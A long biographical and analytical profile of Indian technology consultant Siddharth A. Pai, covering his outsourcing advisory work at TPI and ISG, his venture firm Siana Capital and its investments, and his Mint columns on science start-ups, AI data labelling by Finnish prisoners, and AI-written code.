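# Siddharth Pai: technology consultant, venture investor and Mint columnist

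## Technology consulting and outsourcing advice, from BearingPoint to ISG

Siddharth A. Pai, who usually goes by Sid Pai, is an Indian technology consultant who spent about a decade advising companies on outsourcing, or paying outside firms to run operations such as IT systems or payroll. He headed the Indian office of Technology Partners International (TPI), an American sourcing adviser, and later the Asia Pacific business of Information Services Group (ISG), the US-listed company that bought TPI. He then co-founded the venture fund manager Siana Capital, and writes on technology for the Indian business newspaper Mint.

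Two other men with similar names work in related fields. Siddarth Pai, spelled without the second h, is a founding partner of the Bangalore venture firm 3one4 Capital. Like Siddharth A. Pai, he invests in Indian start-ups. According to Entrepreneur's *Siddarth Pai*, he is a policy expert at iSPIRT, a think-tank for the Indian software-product industry, and was part of the team that petitioned the government over the "angel tax", a levy on money that start-ups raise from investors. He also co-chairs the regulatory affairs committee of the Indian Venture Capital Association, according to Entrepreneur India's *Siddarth Pai*. The other man, Siddharth Pai, is a principal at the consultancy ADL in London and specialises in technology and media, according to Cutter's *Siddharth Pai*. The surest way to identify the outsourcing adviser is by his full name in Indian company records, Siddharth Ammembal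 Pai.

### How a sourcing adviser works

A large company may sign a major outsourcing contract once in several years, while suppliers negotiate such contracts all the time. Sourcing advisers sell the buyer the experience it lacks. ISG's *Form 10-K* for 2013, its annual report to US regulators, describes services that continue throughout a contract's term.

The adviser first assesses how the client does a piece of work and what it costs, then compares the result with data from earlier engagements. The client may reorganise the work internally, outsource it, or do some of each. TPI also advised multinationals on a further option, the captive centre, an offshore office that the client owns and staffs. If the client outsources, the adviser helps it choose a supplier, structures the deal and takes part in the negotiation. After the signing, the adviser can stay on to monitor the supplier's performance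 and costs, a service that ISG sells under multi-year contracts. Every engagement also adds prices and terms to the adviser's database, which improves later assessments.

ISG stresses its independence, since it does not run the work that clients outsource and so has no bid of its own to favour. But it sells research to suppliers as well as buyers, and it does better when companies keep signing and renegotiating contracts. Pai made nearly all his market comments of these years as an executive of such a firm, usually while presenting its data, and they are best read with that commercial interest in mind.

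Those comments use two measures of contract size. Total contract value (TCV) is the amount a contract is expected to pay over its life, and annual contract value (ACV) is the TCV divided by the contract's length in years. eWorld's *Outsourcing* (2010), an interview with Pai and his colleague Melany Williams, gives the example of a $100 million contract, which has an ACV of $10 million if it runs for ten years and $20 million if it runs for five. The choice of measure matters when contracts get shorter, because replacing the ten-year contract with a five-year one at the same annual price halves the TCV but leaves the ACV unchanged.

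### Posts and dates

Pai's early career is thinly documented. Siana's biography of him lists senior roles at IBM and KPMG but gives no dates, and the notes for the podcast *EP 8 Sid Pai gives tips for tech entrepreneurs and more* (2021) give none either. The biography omits BearingPoint, where Pai was managing director and head of the Indian business. BearingPoint began as KPMG's American consulting arm and changed its name in 2002, so the KPMG entry may cover some of the same years.

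CIOL's *Sourcing advisory firm TPI opens India office*, an undated news report, describes Pai as the former head of BearingPoint India and covers his move to TPI. He said TPI was opening its Bangalore office then because Indian contracts were "getting larger and more specific". The report probably dates from 2005 or soon after. Paperli's *Siddharth Ammembal Pai* lists him as a past director of TPI Advisory Services India Private Limited, whose registration number gives 2005 as its year of incorporation. The report is unlikely to be later than 2007, because it describes TPI as an independent firm and ISG completed its purchase of TPI on 16 November 2007.

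Pai was still partner and managing director of TPI India in September 2011. In January 2012, ISG announced that it was merging TPI and two other brands under its own name. By February 2014, Pai was partner and president of ISG Asia Pacific, according to ISG's *Asia Pacific Sees Rise in Second-Half Contracts* (2014), and he still held that title a year later (ISG, 2015).

ISG's Asia Pacific revenue in 2013 was $21.3 million, about a tenth of the company's total of $211 million. Australia accounted for $16.1 million of the regional revenue. Siana credits Pai with international profit-and-loss responsibility of over $500 million. This is more than double ISG's total revenue for 2013, so the figure must add up several years or come largely from his earlier employers.

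Siana also describes him as "President, Board Member, and Chief Strategy Officer" at ISG. The presidency is well attested, at least for Asia Pacific, but Siana is the only source for the strategy title. The board seat looks doubtful if it means the board of the listed parent. Six directors, including the chairman, signed the annual report of 7 March 2014, and six signed ISG's *Form 10-K* for 2015 on 10 March 2016. Pai was not among them either time. US rules require only a majority of directors to sign, and he could have served briefly between the two dates, so this does not quite prove that he was never on the board. A simpler explanation is that "board member" refers to his directorship of TPI's Indian company, a subsidiary.

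The date he left ISG is also uncertain. The last source that clearly places him there is the company's release of 2 February 2015. Tofler's *Siddharth Ammembal Pai*, another registry listing, dates his appointment at Tekinroads Consulting to 1 June 2016. By 2018, ISG's leadership list did not include him and showed Todd Lavieri as president for both the Americas and Asia Pacific. The Tekinroads appointment suggests he had left by mid-2016, though he could have joined that partnership before leaving ISG.

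### Eighty billion dollars or twenty

Siana says Pai has negotiated contracts worth over $80 billion. The podcast's makers wrote in January 2021 that he had "advised and completed" over $20 billion of deals. Neither source lists the contracts, gives the years or explains how it reached its total.

Both figures could be right. A total for negotiations will normally exceed one for completed deals, because some negotiations end without a signature and a renegotiated contract can be counted twice. Siana's figure also includes mergers and acquisitions. The totals may also differ because a partner can count every contract his team worked on or only those he led.

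In *Growth rates of 2003-07 are a thing of the past*, a 2011 Business Line interview, Pai said that TPI advised on contracts worth $25-30 billion a year, which would come to $250-300 billion over ten years. If all of Pai's $80 billion came from his time there, he helped with more than a quarter of the firm's worldwide business. The $20 billion would be 7 or 8 per cent. The smaller figure is easier to believe for one partner, but his years at IBM, KPMG and BearingPoint could account for part of the larger one.

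Either way, clients agreed to pay these sums to suppliers. ISG bills its own work at a fixed fee or by time and materials. Its 2011 revenue was $184 million, less than 1 per cent of the contract value Pai quoted for that year.

### The advice to globalise

In *Short-Term Slowdown?*, an early 2008 post for TPI's blog, Pai considered whether a recession would send more work offshore, a question the American slump had made urgent in India. He thought it would in the long run, because offshoring saves money. In the short run, he expected the India-heritage providers (IT services companies that started in India, such as TCS, Infosys and Wipro) to suffer along with everyone else.

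Pai's more ambitious claim in the post was that "the era of labor arbitrage orientation is ending." Labour arbitrage is the profit a supplier makes from the gap between wages in India and wages in the client's country. Pai argued that the providers had grown so fast under unusual conditions. Few clients had yet bought their main service, writing and maintaining business software, offshore, and Indian tax breaks had lifted their profits. But the tax breaks were due to end, and the providers had already taken a large share of the software work. Clients had also begun to worry about depending on a single country or network, and about the privacy of data sent abroad. He predicted that in 2008-10 simple offshore arrangements would give way to complex bundled ones, in which a supplier takes charge of a whole service.

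He therefore advised the providers to spread both sales and delivery beyond India, hire more non-Indians, delegate more authority and accept more of the risk in their contracts. He added that few of them had seriously attempted any of this.

One of Pai's own figures fits poorly with his argument. TPI's index for the last quarter of 2007 showed that the value of contracts won by India-heritage providers rose about 42 per cent from a year earlier. Pai presented this as a sign that they had already captured much of their market, but a provider's chief executive could just as easily have seen it as a reason to change nothing.

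That is roughly what happened, according to Pai's later account. In the eWorld interview he still said that suppliers in most European countries needed local account managers, local relationships and the local language. Williams said that about 70 per cent of British outsourcing deals involved a significant element of global delivery, against 50 per cent in Germany and 30 per cent in France. In September 2011 Pai told Business Line that the big Indian providers had expanded abroad mainly to other cheap places, such as Brazil for TCS. He said they had not each hired 5,000 delivery staff in the United States or Britain.

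He also gave the reason, which is the best objection to his advice. Hiring local staff would cut profits, and the providers were earning margins of 28-29 per cent, a level he called unthinkable in the global context. They had the market for contracts under $50 million almost entirely to themselves. In 2008 he had declared this era to be ending, but three years later, beyond the window he had set for the change, the providers were still very profitable. Pai argued that consulting and other higher-end work needs people near the client, so the providers were shutting themselves out of it and would have to globalise "at some stage". He may well be right that this limits their growth, but the claim is weaker than the one he made in 2008 and gives no date.

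### What happened to the billion-dollar deal

In the same interview, Pai said that seven or eight years earlier TPI had advised on roughly 30 outsourcing transactions a year, with a combined total contract value of $25-30 billion. In 2011, he said, the annual value was the same but the number of transactions was 120-140.

The first pair of figures gives an average of $830 million to $1 billion, which Pai rounded to a billion dollars a deal. The second gives an average of about $179 million ($25 billion over 140 deals) to $250 million ($30 billion over 120 deals), a fall of roughly three quarters or more. Yet later in the interview Pai described $50-150 million as "what the average deal size is today", a range below even the lowest average from his own figures.

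Pai was probably talking about two different groups of contracts. The $25-30 billion figure covers deals TPI advised on, and clients who hire an adviser tend to have big contracts. The $50-150 million range fits the market as a whole. TPI tracked contracts worth more than $25 million, whether or not it had advised on them, and Deccan Herald reported from TPI's 2010 data that the average new contract had shrunk from $358 million in 2000 to $105 million, near the middle of Pai's range. A few very large contracts would also pull the average for the deals TPI advised on well above their typical size.

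Pai told Deccan Herald that contracts were shrinking because the first generation of large, multi-year deals was coming up for renewal, and clients tended to split the work into smaller parcels when they renewed. Restructured contracts made up 34 per cent of the value signed in 2010 up to that point, compared with about 20 per cent in the previous three years. In 2014 he added that lower service costs and stronger competition had cut prices, and that work once given to a single supplier now went to several specialists. Clients also wanted to avoid having too many suppliers. Pai told Business Line that one client had discovered it was using more than 400, many of them with two, three or ten people, and that clients wanted about six.

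This gave the Indian providers an opportunity to grow. Pai called the $50-150 million range "the true battleground" because multinationals such as IBM still held the $200-300 million contracts, and existing suppliers kept contracts of that size 89 per cent of the time at renewal.

His summary, "Large deals have died out", went too far and does not fit his own remark about IBM's contracts of $200-300 million, unless "large" means a billion or more. ISG later counted five mega-relationships, its term for contracts worth at least $100 million a year, in Asia Pacific alone in 2014. ISG's *The Surprise Behind 2015's Strong Finish* (2016) reported nine worldwide in a single quarter. ISG treated that quarter as an anomaly in a market moving towards smaller and shorter contracts, so Pai was right that big contracts were becoming rarer, though they still came in bursts.

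Pai also predicted in 2011 that telecoms companies, then in a slump, would start spending again in two or three years. In Asia Pacific, their outsourcing collapsed in 2013, the worst year on record for media and telecoms, and then nearly tripled in 2014. The recovery there came three years after his prediction and was partly due to how bad 2013 had been.

### Was 2012 an aberration?

ISG put the annual contract value (ACV) of Asia Pacific contracts signed in 2013 at $2 billion, far below 2012, and counted 126 contracts. In February 2014 Pai said the record year now looked like "an aberration, rather than the beginning of a new era". He pointed out that the value of the very largest contracts and of those under $40 million had both been in line with their five-year averages in 2013. The shortfall was in contracts worth $40-99 million a year, which fell from 12 to three.

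A year later, ISG called 2014 one of the region's best years ever. ACV rose 45 per cent to about $3 billion, and IT outsourcing reached a record $2.62 billion.

Judging the remark requires the 2012 total, on which ISG's release is unreliable. ISG reported that the regional total fell 80 per cent in 2013, which would put 2012 at $10 billion. But it also reported that IT outsourcing fell by only 5 per cent and business process outsourcing (contracting out work such as payroll or customer service) by almost 80 per cent. The fall in the total must lie between those two figures, and since IT was by far the larger part in 2013, it cannot be anywhere near 80 per cent. Growth rates ISG published a year later imply that IT outsourcing came to about $1.75 billion in 2013 and business process work to about $0.3 billion. The 2012 figures would then be roughly $1.8 billion and $1.4 billion, or $3.2 billion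 together. These are estimates from rounded numbers, but they put the 2014 total within about a tenth of the 2012 total that was supposedly an aberration.

Pai's remark proved wrong about the region's total in less than a year. It was more accurate about the big business process outsourcing contracts that had made 2012 exceptional. India's ACV had dropped from $1.4 billion to $400 million when those contracts were not repeated, and although ISG reported that it doubled in 2014, it recovered only to about $800 million. Business process outsourcing across the region shrank again that year, to its fewest contracts in a decade.

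The recovery was also narrow. Restructured contracts, including large awards at the Indian telecoms company Airtel and the Australian airline Qantas, accounted for about $640 million of the $920 million increase, and two thirds of the year's value fell in the first half. The second half, at around $1 billion, was no better than either half of 2013. At the time, Pai expected growth in the first half of 2015 to be "flat at best", and warned that Japan, where TCS and Wipro had won large contracts with Mitsubishi and Takeda, would probably slip back if big awards became scarce.

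## Siana Capital and its investments in deep science

After working at ISG, Pai co-founded Siana Capital Management, a venture fund manager in Bangalore. Venture fund managers collect money from investors, buy stakes in young companies and try to sell those stakes later at a profit. Siana specialises in deep science (or deep tech) start-ups, which build on new scientific or engineering work and usually protect it with patents.

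### Founders and founding date

Pai's co-founder, Archana Hingorani, had been chief executive of IL&FS Investment Managers, the private equity arm of an Indian infrastructure finance group. Siana credits her with managing over $3.8 billion and leading 14 funds through more than 150 transactions. Pai brought long experience negotiating technology contracts and a network among companies that buy and sell IT services. His biography mentions mentoring start-ups and investing his own money in them as an angel investor, but no earlier fund.

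The third partner, Dinesh Goel, had run ISG's India business. He had also spent almost ten years in Accenture's strategy practice and three at Infosys, according to *Dinesh Goel*, a 2025 profile on the website of the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India. So two of the three partners came from the same consultancy, and only Hingorani's biography includes running a fund before Siana.

Siana was incorporated on 15 December 2017, according to a copy of the company registry, *SIANA CAPITAL MANAGEMENT LLP*. VCDir's *Siana Capital Management* also dates the firm to 2017, but Altss' *Siana Capital Management* gives 2018. Hingorani's last day at IL&FS Investment Managers was 30 April 2017, according to Business Standard's *Board of IL&FS Investment Managers approves resignation of director* (2017). By March 2018, the magazine Businessworld was calling her Siana's founder in Jaggi's profile,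 *Leading With A Mission* (2018).

The registry copy also dates the partners' appointments to August 2018 for Pai, February 2021 for Hingorani and October 2022 for Goel. Hingorani, at least, must have started work before the listed date, and the dates probably record later changes of formal status. According to Siana's website, the team has worked together on transactions since 2017. That is possible, but the earliest Siana investment in the directories dates from December 2020.

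### How the fund is meant to work

Siana looks for companies with technology that rivals cannot easily copy, usually because it is patented. The companies should also have "stabilized product-market fit", meaning customers already buy the product and demand looks steady. Siana invests at Series A or Series B, the first two large rounds of venture funding after seed money, and typically puts in $1-3 million.

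The partners stay involved after that. Goel serves on company boards as a director or observer and helps founders with strategy and competition. Siana also introduces founders to people through its partners' networks. Siana finally exits by selling its shares to a larger company, to another investor or on the stock market, and returns the proceeds to its own investors.

Suppose Siana pays $2 million for 10 per cent of a company. Later funding rounds create new shares and might reduce that stake to 7 per cent. If a buyer then pays $100 million for the whole company, Siana receives about $7 million, or three and a half times what it paid. If the company fails, the stake is worth nothing.

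Siana avoids the seed stage because that kind of failure is most common there. A seed company may have only a laboratory result, and nobody knows whether the product will work or whether anyone will pay for it. By Series A, earlier investors have paid to find out. Later investors pay more per share for that knowledge and still face many risks. A patent stops rivals from copying a product but does not make customers want it. Sales can stall, regulators can take longer than expected, and the next funding round may not come. A small shareholder also usually cannot force a sale. Siana responds to these risks by spreading its money across stages, technologies, industries and investment sizes.

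### The case for patient money

At TechSparks 2018, a conference run by the start-up news site YourStory, Pai argued that Indian investors had crowded into internet commerce and neglected work from universities and scientists. He said companies built on such work need investors who are willing to wait. A new drug needs years of testing before anyone may sell it, whereas customers can show within weeks whether they like an online shop.

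Venture funds also have limited time to wait for results, because investors typically commit their money for about ten years. The manager spends the first few years buying stakes and the rest selling them. If the science takes longer, the manager has to sell early, ask for an extension or find someone to take over the stake.

Datta (2017), the chairman of Hingorani's old firm, wrote to shareholders that a cash shortage among Indian companies had delayed some of that year's planned sales. He hoped to sell a substantial part of the portfolio soon, which would help the firm raise new capital. A manager who sells late may therefore also struggle to raise the next fund.

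Zumutor Biologics is the best test of Pai's argument among Siana's investments. Founded in 2013, with offices in Bangalore and Boston, the company develops antibodies that prompt natural killer cells, a part of the immune system, to attack tumours. In December 2021 it raised $6.2 million from Siana and two existing investors, Accel and Bharat Innovation Fund. Siana led the round, according to Inc42's *Biotech Startup Zumutor Raises $6.2 Mn Funding From Siana Capital, Existing Investors*, but Zumutor's own statement, carried by BioSpectrum India, lists Siana only as a new investor.

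Zumutor's chief executive, Kavitha Iyer Rodrigues, said the pandemic had delayed the first human trial of its main drug, ZM008, and that she now expected the trial to start in mid-2022, according to siliconindia's *Biotech Startup Zumutor Biologics raises $6.2 million led by Siana Capital*. In June 2026 the drug was still in phase 1, the earliest stage of human testing, and Zumutor had just raised another $7.3 million, partly to speed up that trial, according to Women Entrepreneurs Review's *Zumutor Biologics Raises $7.3 Mn in Pre-Series B Round* (2026). The company said the early results were promising, but by then 13 years had passed since its founding and four and a half since Siana's investment.

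Siana does not have to wait until the drug reaches pharmacies to sell its stake. Rodrigues planned to look for a larger drug company to license ZM008 once phase 1 had shown that it was safe, and said Zumutor might then consider a stock market listing. Either step could let an early investor sell. That answers the objection about fixed terms well, but it depends on phase 1 finishing in time. Siana has not published the term of its fund, but a ten-year fund that started in 2018 would have to sell by 2028.

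Investing at Series A also shortened Siana's wait for a return. Zumutor had raised $27 million by the end of the 2021 round, about $21 million of it from other investors before Siana arrived. This approach is sensible for a fund with a deadline, but it leaves others to provide the longest-term funding. The university research that Pai thought investors were neglecting often needs money well before Series A.

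The investment also stretched Siana's rules. Siana avoids seed companies because of their scientific risk, but Zumutor carried much of the same risk, since in 2021 it had no product on sale and had not yet tested its main drug in people.

### How deep is the science?

The table lists the rounds in which Siana is known to have invested. The amounts are what each company raised from all its investors, since Siana's own share is rarely public. The figures for Ayekart come from Rediff's *Ayekart Raises $6.5 Million for Agri-Tech Expansion*, and those for CoreOps.AI come from Entrepreneur India's *CoreOps.AI Raises USD 3.5 Mn in Pre Series A* (2025). The rest come from a directory page, Pipeseed's *Siana Capital Management*. Another directory page, Fundable's *Siana Capital*, lists a ninth company, Farm Infinity, but gives no amount.

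| Date | Company | Business | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Gramophone | Farm supplies and advice | $3.4 million |
| October 2021 | GramCover | Rural insurance marketplace | $7 million |
| October 2021 | Gramophone | Farm supplies and advice | $10 million |
| December 2021 | Zumutor Biologics | Cancer drugs | $6.2 million |
| March 2022 | ekincare | Health benefits for employers | $15 million |
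| February 2024 | Ayekart | Finance and supply chains for the food trade | $6.5 million |
| August 2024 | Metadome.ai | Virtual and augmented reality for sales | $6.5 million |
| February 2025 | The Energy Company | Batteries for electric vehicles | $2 million |
| December 2025 | CoreOps.AI | AI software for large companies | $3.5 million |

Zumutor clearly fits Pai's description of neglected science, and The Energy Company's batteries probably do too. But GramCover and ekincare are online platforms, and Ayekart sells finance and supply-chain services. All three are closer to the internet commerce that Pai said was attracting too much money, although they serve farmers, food businesses and employers rather than online shoppers. Siana can still call them deep innovation because it defines the term broadly. Its focus includes "any sector transforming itself through AI and Machine Learning",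 according to the Council for Inclusive Capitalism's *Siana Capital Management LLP*.

Gramophone, the first company in the table, shrank despite having real customers. It sells seeds, fertiliser and other supplies to farmers and advises them on growing crops. Siana led its Series B round of Rs 25 crore ($3.4 million; a crore is ten million), according to Firstpost's *Agritech startup Gramophone has raised Rs 25 crore in a funding round*.

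Gramophone's revenue fell from Rs 315.7 crore in the year to March 2023 to Rs 98.2 crore the next year, because it closed the part of the business that helped farmers sell their harvests. The closure also cut its net loss by about 40 per cent, to Rs 34.8 crore, according to Inc42's *Gramophone's FY24 Revenue Slumps 69% To INR 98 Cr*. Revenue fell again, to about Rs 67 crore, in the year to March 2025. Funding for Indian farm-technology start-ups also fell, from $802 million in 2022 to $178 million in 2023, and was $96 million in the first half of 2025, according to Entrackr's *BharatAgri shuts down operations amid funding crunch*.

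Gramophone then arranged to combine with Unnati, a larger farm-supplies company, in exchange for shares. Entrepreneur reported that the internet company Info Edge, which held about 40 per cent of Gramophone through a subsidiary, would swap its holding for Unnati shares and invest another Rs 35 crore. That would give it about 20.5 per cent of Unnati, falling to 18.48 per cent once Unnati issued shares to Gramophone's other shareholders. The drop implies that those shareholders would together receive about a tenth of the enlarged company, worth very roughly Rs 65-70 crore at the price implied by Info Edge's cash investment.

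If Siana kept its stake, it would own part of that tenth. It would have exchanged shares in one private company for shares in another and would still need to find a buyer.

Metadome.ai comes closer to meeting Siana's rule that a product should already sell. Its software lets shoppers examine goods in virtual or augmented reality, and its customers include Hewlett Packard, Tata Motors and Asian Paints. In August 2024 it raised $6.5 million in equity and debt, led by Siana and an existing investor, Chiratae Ventures (Vardhan, 2024, *Metadome.ai raises $6.5 Mn led by Siana Capital and Chiratae*). The company said it had more than doubled its customer count since the previous year.

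### Was it a $100 million fund?

YourStory called Siana a $100 million fund in 2018, when the firm was about a year old or less. This could mean that Siana had raised the money or was trying to. New funds usually announce a target, then a first close when some investors have committed, and later a final close. Calling the Mumbai firm Piper Serica's fund an "Rs 800 crore fund" at its first close would be common but misleading, because it had only Rs 300 crore of its Rs 800 crore target, according to Outlook Business' *Piper Serica announced the first close of its ₹800 crore Bharat Tech*.

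No public record shows that Siana closed its fund at $100 million, and Altss lists its assets under management as undisclosed. Its investments suggest that it raised much less. The nine rounds in the table total about $60 million, so Siana would have spent less than $100 million on them even as the only investor. At its usual $1-3 million per investment, it would have put $9-27 million into the nine companies. Follow-on investments, or deals missing from the directories, could raise that figure, but $100 million was most likely a target that Siana did not reach.

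Other firms have since raised large sums for deep tech. Yali Capital closed its first fund at Rs 893 crore, or about $104 million, above its initial target of Rs 500 crore, according to Entrepreneur India's *Yali Capital Closes ₹893 Crore Deep Tech Fund* (2025). Navam Capital closed its first at over Rs 315 crore, about $35 million, according to Entrepreneur India's *Navam Capital's Maiden Fund Raises Over INR 315 Cr at Final Close* (2026). Pai's complaint that investors were neglecting the field was therefore weaker by 2026 than when he made it, and Siana had more competition for good companies.

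### Recent investments and exits

Siana was still investing in 2025 and had moved towards younger companies. The Energy Company and CoreOps.AI both raised pre-Series A rounds, which come before the Series A and B rounds in Siana's stated strategy.

Siana co-led The Energy Company's $2 million funding round with other investors. The company had partnered with the electric scooter maker Ather Energy to connect its batteries to a network of more than 2,000 charging stations, according to Inc42's *The Energy Company Bags $2 Mn To Boost EV Batteries, Energy Storage*.

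CoreOps.AI, founded in 2024, helps large companies modernise old computer systems and automate work with AI agents, according to Inc42's *CoreOps.AI Raises $3.5 Mn To Help Enterprises Automate Workflows*. Pai and Goel had spent years advising that kind of customer, so they were probably better placed to judge this company than a cancer drug.

Reports of Zumutor's June 2026 funding round did not name Siana among the investors. Siana may have kept its existing shares, but if it did not invest in the round, its percentage of the company will have shrunk.

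Pipeseed records no exits for Siana. Its list predates the CoreOps.AI deal and may be incomplete, but no sale of a Siana holding has become public since. This is not unusual for a firm that made its first known investment at the end of 2020. Until Siana sells a holding, however, there are no returns to judge Pai by as a fund manager.

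## The Mint column and public comment on technology policy

During his years in outsourcing, Pai reached the public mostly through newspaper interviews and press releases, where he explained his firm's data. In Mint he writes under his own name and on a wider range of subjects. The column's start date is unclear, but he was contributing to the paper by about 2017, probably before Siana existed.

### The changing byline

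In *Start-ups and science*, a column reprinted by the Society for Innovation and Development, Mint introduced Pai as "a world-renowned technology consultant" who had led over $20 billion of outsourcing transactions. Some months later he wrote about the subject again in *The struggle of deep science start-ups*, which he also posted on LinkedIn. It probably dates from 2017, since Pai treats a book of that year, *Venture Investing in Science*, as new. The note beneath the second column omitted "world-renowned" and added that he now advised boards, chief executives and investors, but neither column's note mentioned Siana.

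The $20 billion total is the same in these notes and the January 2021 podcast, which is consistent with it covering only deals from a consulting career that had ended. The word "led" also suggests a narrower count than Siana's $80 billion. But newspaper contributors usually supply these descriptions themselves, so Mint's version is not independent confirmation.

Siana appeared in the byline in the second half of 2018 or soon after, when Pai and his partner Dinesh Goel wrote *Life lessons from India's science startups*, which the Society for Innovation and Development also reprinted. The article is undated but mentions Apple's market value passing $1 trillion, which happened in August 2018. Mint identified both men as partners in a venture firm focused on Indian deep science and technology. In April 2019 it called Pai the founder of Siana, "a venture fund management company focused on tech".

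By then he was referring to earlier pieces "in this column", which indicates that he had a regular place in the paper. He began a March 2025 column by recalling what he had written the week before. That is consistent with a weekly schedule, but two consecutive weeks are little evidence of how often he wrote in other years.

### The case for science start-ups

In his early columns, Pai argued that Indian investors were neglecting science, an argument he later repeated at the TechSparks conference. He wrote *Start-ups and science* after meeting two leaders of the Society for Innovation and Development (SID), which incubates companies at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore.

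One SID company was building a drone to carry up to 10 kilograms over long distances. Pai suggested that it could transport donor organs, and recalled that police had recently cleared a road to get a heart from Chennai to a Bangalore hospital. Another company was developing a box that could run 14 blood tests without a laboratory technician, which would help villages with no laboratory nearby. Such companies depended on a few angel investors and on money corporations had set aside for social causes, and Pai thought they deserved proper investment.

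He gave good reasons to want these products but much weaker reasons to expect a profit from them. He wrote that the researchers' passion was "bound to eventually arrive at results of immense value". Plenty of passionate researchers fail, and a valuable result can still lose money for its funders. Siana later adopted much stricter tests, including patents and evidence of steady demand.

Pai also complained that venture capitalists wanted to sell their stakes within two or three years. Even a ten-year fund may have to sell that soon if it buys a stake in its seventh year. The pressure then comes from the fund's terms, and a new fund with the same terms will have the same problem.

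In *The struggle of deep science start-ups*, Pai cited an explanation from Ilan Gur, founding director of Cyclotron Road, an American organisation that backs hard science. Gur argued that many projects are too applied for university laboratories, which look for new discoveries, and too uncertain for companies, which want to see a market first. A software developer can test a product in months with little more than a laptop, whereas someone developing a semiconductor needs expensive equipment and may need years.

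Pai took a second argument from *Venture Investing in Science*, by Douglas Jamison and Stephen Waite. They warned of a "diversity breakdown", in which venture investors put so much into software that a fall in one industry could bring down the whole venture system. Their main example of what investors were missing was Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer company that returned 500 times its backers' money. One such success shows that science companies can pay off, but not what they return on average. The argument about concentration is stronger because it holds even if science companies earn no more than software companies.

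Pai hoped that Indian IT companies would fill part of the gap. Wipro was working with the Indian Institute of Science on 3D printing, and TCS and Bosch were working with it on smart factories. He was less hopeful by the time he wrote with Goel. They complained that, with small exceptions, Indian corporations were neither funding research nor buying companies for their patents.

### What the 2018 figures support

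Pai and Goel argued that an innovative economy needs talent, government support, corporate support and finance. They wrote that India had the talent and its government had become more active, so companies and private investors now had to contribute.

They supported this with figures on Indian research. India produced about a quarter as many papers as China. It had 989 highly cited papers in 2012-16, against 7,213 for China and 15,000 for the United States. The American chip company Qualcomm alone filed 1,840 patent applications in 2016-17, more than twice as many as India's leading public laboratories and technology institutes combined.

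India's share of highly cited papers was only about a seventh of China's, a wider gap than in papers overall, so it had fewer strong results to commercialise. More venture capital would help start-ups commercialise existing discoveries, but it cannot solve this shortage. Producing more discoveries depends mainly on universities and public laboratories, which Pai and Goel discussed less.

Pai and Goel's argument depended on their claim that "very few" of the more than 450 registered investment funds focused on deep science, but they gave no number for it. By March 2018, the funds had raised commitments of Rs 1.65 trillion and invested Rs 614 billion, or about 37 per cent. Pai and Goel also reported that annual investment in health technology had grown from $62 million in 2010 to $333 million in 2017. Some of that money probably went to apps and booking services, but the growth suggests that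 private investors were not ignoring every field close to science.

### Prisoners who train AI

In his 2019 Mint column *A Finnish prison experiment and an ethical question*, Pai discussed the human costs of artificial intelligence. He began with Finland's trial of universal basic income, a regular payment that people keep whether or not they work. The government paid 2,000 unemployed people for two years and then ended the scheme. Some technology entrepreneurs, including Elon Musk, had proposed basic income as an answer to unemployment caused by AI.

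Pai objected that such payments require higher taxes and discourage people from looking for work. He cited an OECD estimate that Finland would need to raise income tax by nearly 30 per cent to cover everyone. He offered no evidence from the trial that the payments discourage people from looking for work, although testing this was one of the trial's purposes. He also described the comparison group as employed Finns, which must be a slip, because the trial compared recipients with other unemployed people.

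The rest of the column is about data labelling, the work of marking up examples so that an AI system can learn from them. For a driverless car, a worker might mark which traffic lights are red or which pedestrian is elderly and walking slowly. Companies usually send this work to low-wage countries such as India and Sri Lanka, or offer it online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small tasks.

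A Finnish start-up called Vainu could not easily do that. It was building a database of companies and needed people to read and label hundreds of thousands of business articles, many of them in Finnish. Few people outside Finland can read the language, so Vainu arranged for inmates at prisons in Helsinki and Turku to do the work. Years earlier, while working in outsourcing, Pai had told European suppliers that they needed staff who spoke the local language. Vainu had the same need for much simpler work.

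Vainu said the arrangement taught prisoners useful skills, while critics called it exploitation. Pai leaned towards the critics. He cited research led by Kotaro Hara of Singapore Management University, which found that the median wage on Mechanical Turk was around $2 an hour, and compared that with the American minimum wage of $7.25. But Vainu paid roughly the Mechanical Turk rate to the prison agency, and Pai did not report how much of it reached the inmates. The comparison shows that data labelling pays badly, but whether the prisoners were exploited depends on their own pay and on how freely they could refuse the work.

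Pai said the ethical questions were beyond the scope of the column, despite its headline. He ended by suggesting that AI systems built in this way might be even more exploitative once in use. He gave no reason for this, and the story does not support it, since badly paid workers can label data for a harmless product. His account of how the industry finds cheap labour is more useful than this warning.

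### AI-written code and the need for capital

In *AI is changing the role of venture capital for startups* (4 March 2025), Pai drew on both of his earlier careers. The previous week he had predicted that AI-written code would divide software work between two groups. A few highly paid engineers would fix the code and connect it to a client's business. Small teams of junior engineers with AI assistants would do the rest, replacing the "vast teams" that large projects used to need.

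Pai had been predicting trouble for those teams since at least 2008, when he warned that Indian providers could not rely on low wages for much longer. That warning proved premature. In 2018 he and Goel blamed automation, along with trade restrictions, for slower growth in India's IT exports. The 2025 forecast has a stronger basis than the 2008 warning, because a provider can keep profiting from low-wage programmers when tax breaks end but has less to sell if clients need far fewer programmers.

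How quickly this reduces jobs depends partly on contracts, a subject Pai knows well. If a client pays by the hour, a provider that finishes sooner earns less, so it has little reason to hurry. At a fixed price, the provider keeps the savings until the contract comes up for renewal, when the client can demand a lower price. Staffing could therefore change much more slowly than the technology. Cheaper software may also lead clients to order more of it, which would save some of the jobs.

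Companies that build their own software have a more direct reason to automate, because they keep whatever they save. The Indian advertising-technology company InMobi said it had automated half of its coding and aimed for 80 per cent by the end of the year, according to The Morning Context's *Can your tech team be downsized by half using AI code assistants*. InMobi's engineers also decide what to build, test it and repair it, so automating half the coding does not mean the company needs half as many of them. Pai's forecast allows for this at the top of the profession, but it is less reliable for junior teams, whose work better AI tools can most easily take over.

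In the March column Pai turned his attention from IT providers to start-ups, which he saw as an early sign of what would happen in the wider industry. He wrote that software start-ups used to raise large sums to pay "small armies of programmers". If AI lets them build a product with fewer people, they need less venture capital.

Suppose a start-up spends $1 million a year, including $600,000 on programmers. If AI lets it manage with a third as many programmers, its annual budget falls to $600,000, and two years of work cost $1.2 million instead of $2 million. If investors value the company at $8 million before investing, the founders sell about 13 per cent of it to fund those two years instead of 20 per cent. The budget falls by 40 per cent, much less than the two-thirds cut in programmers, because AI has not reduced the other costs.

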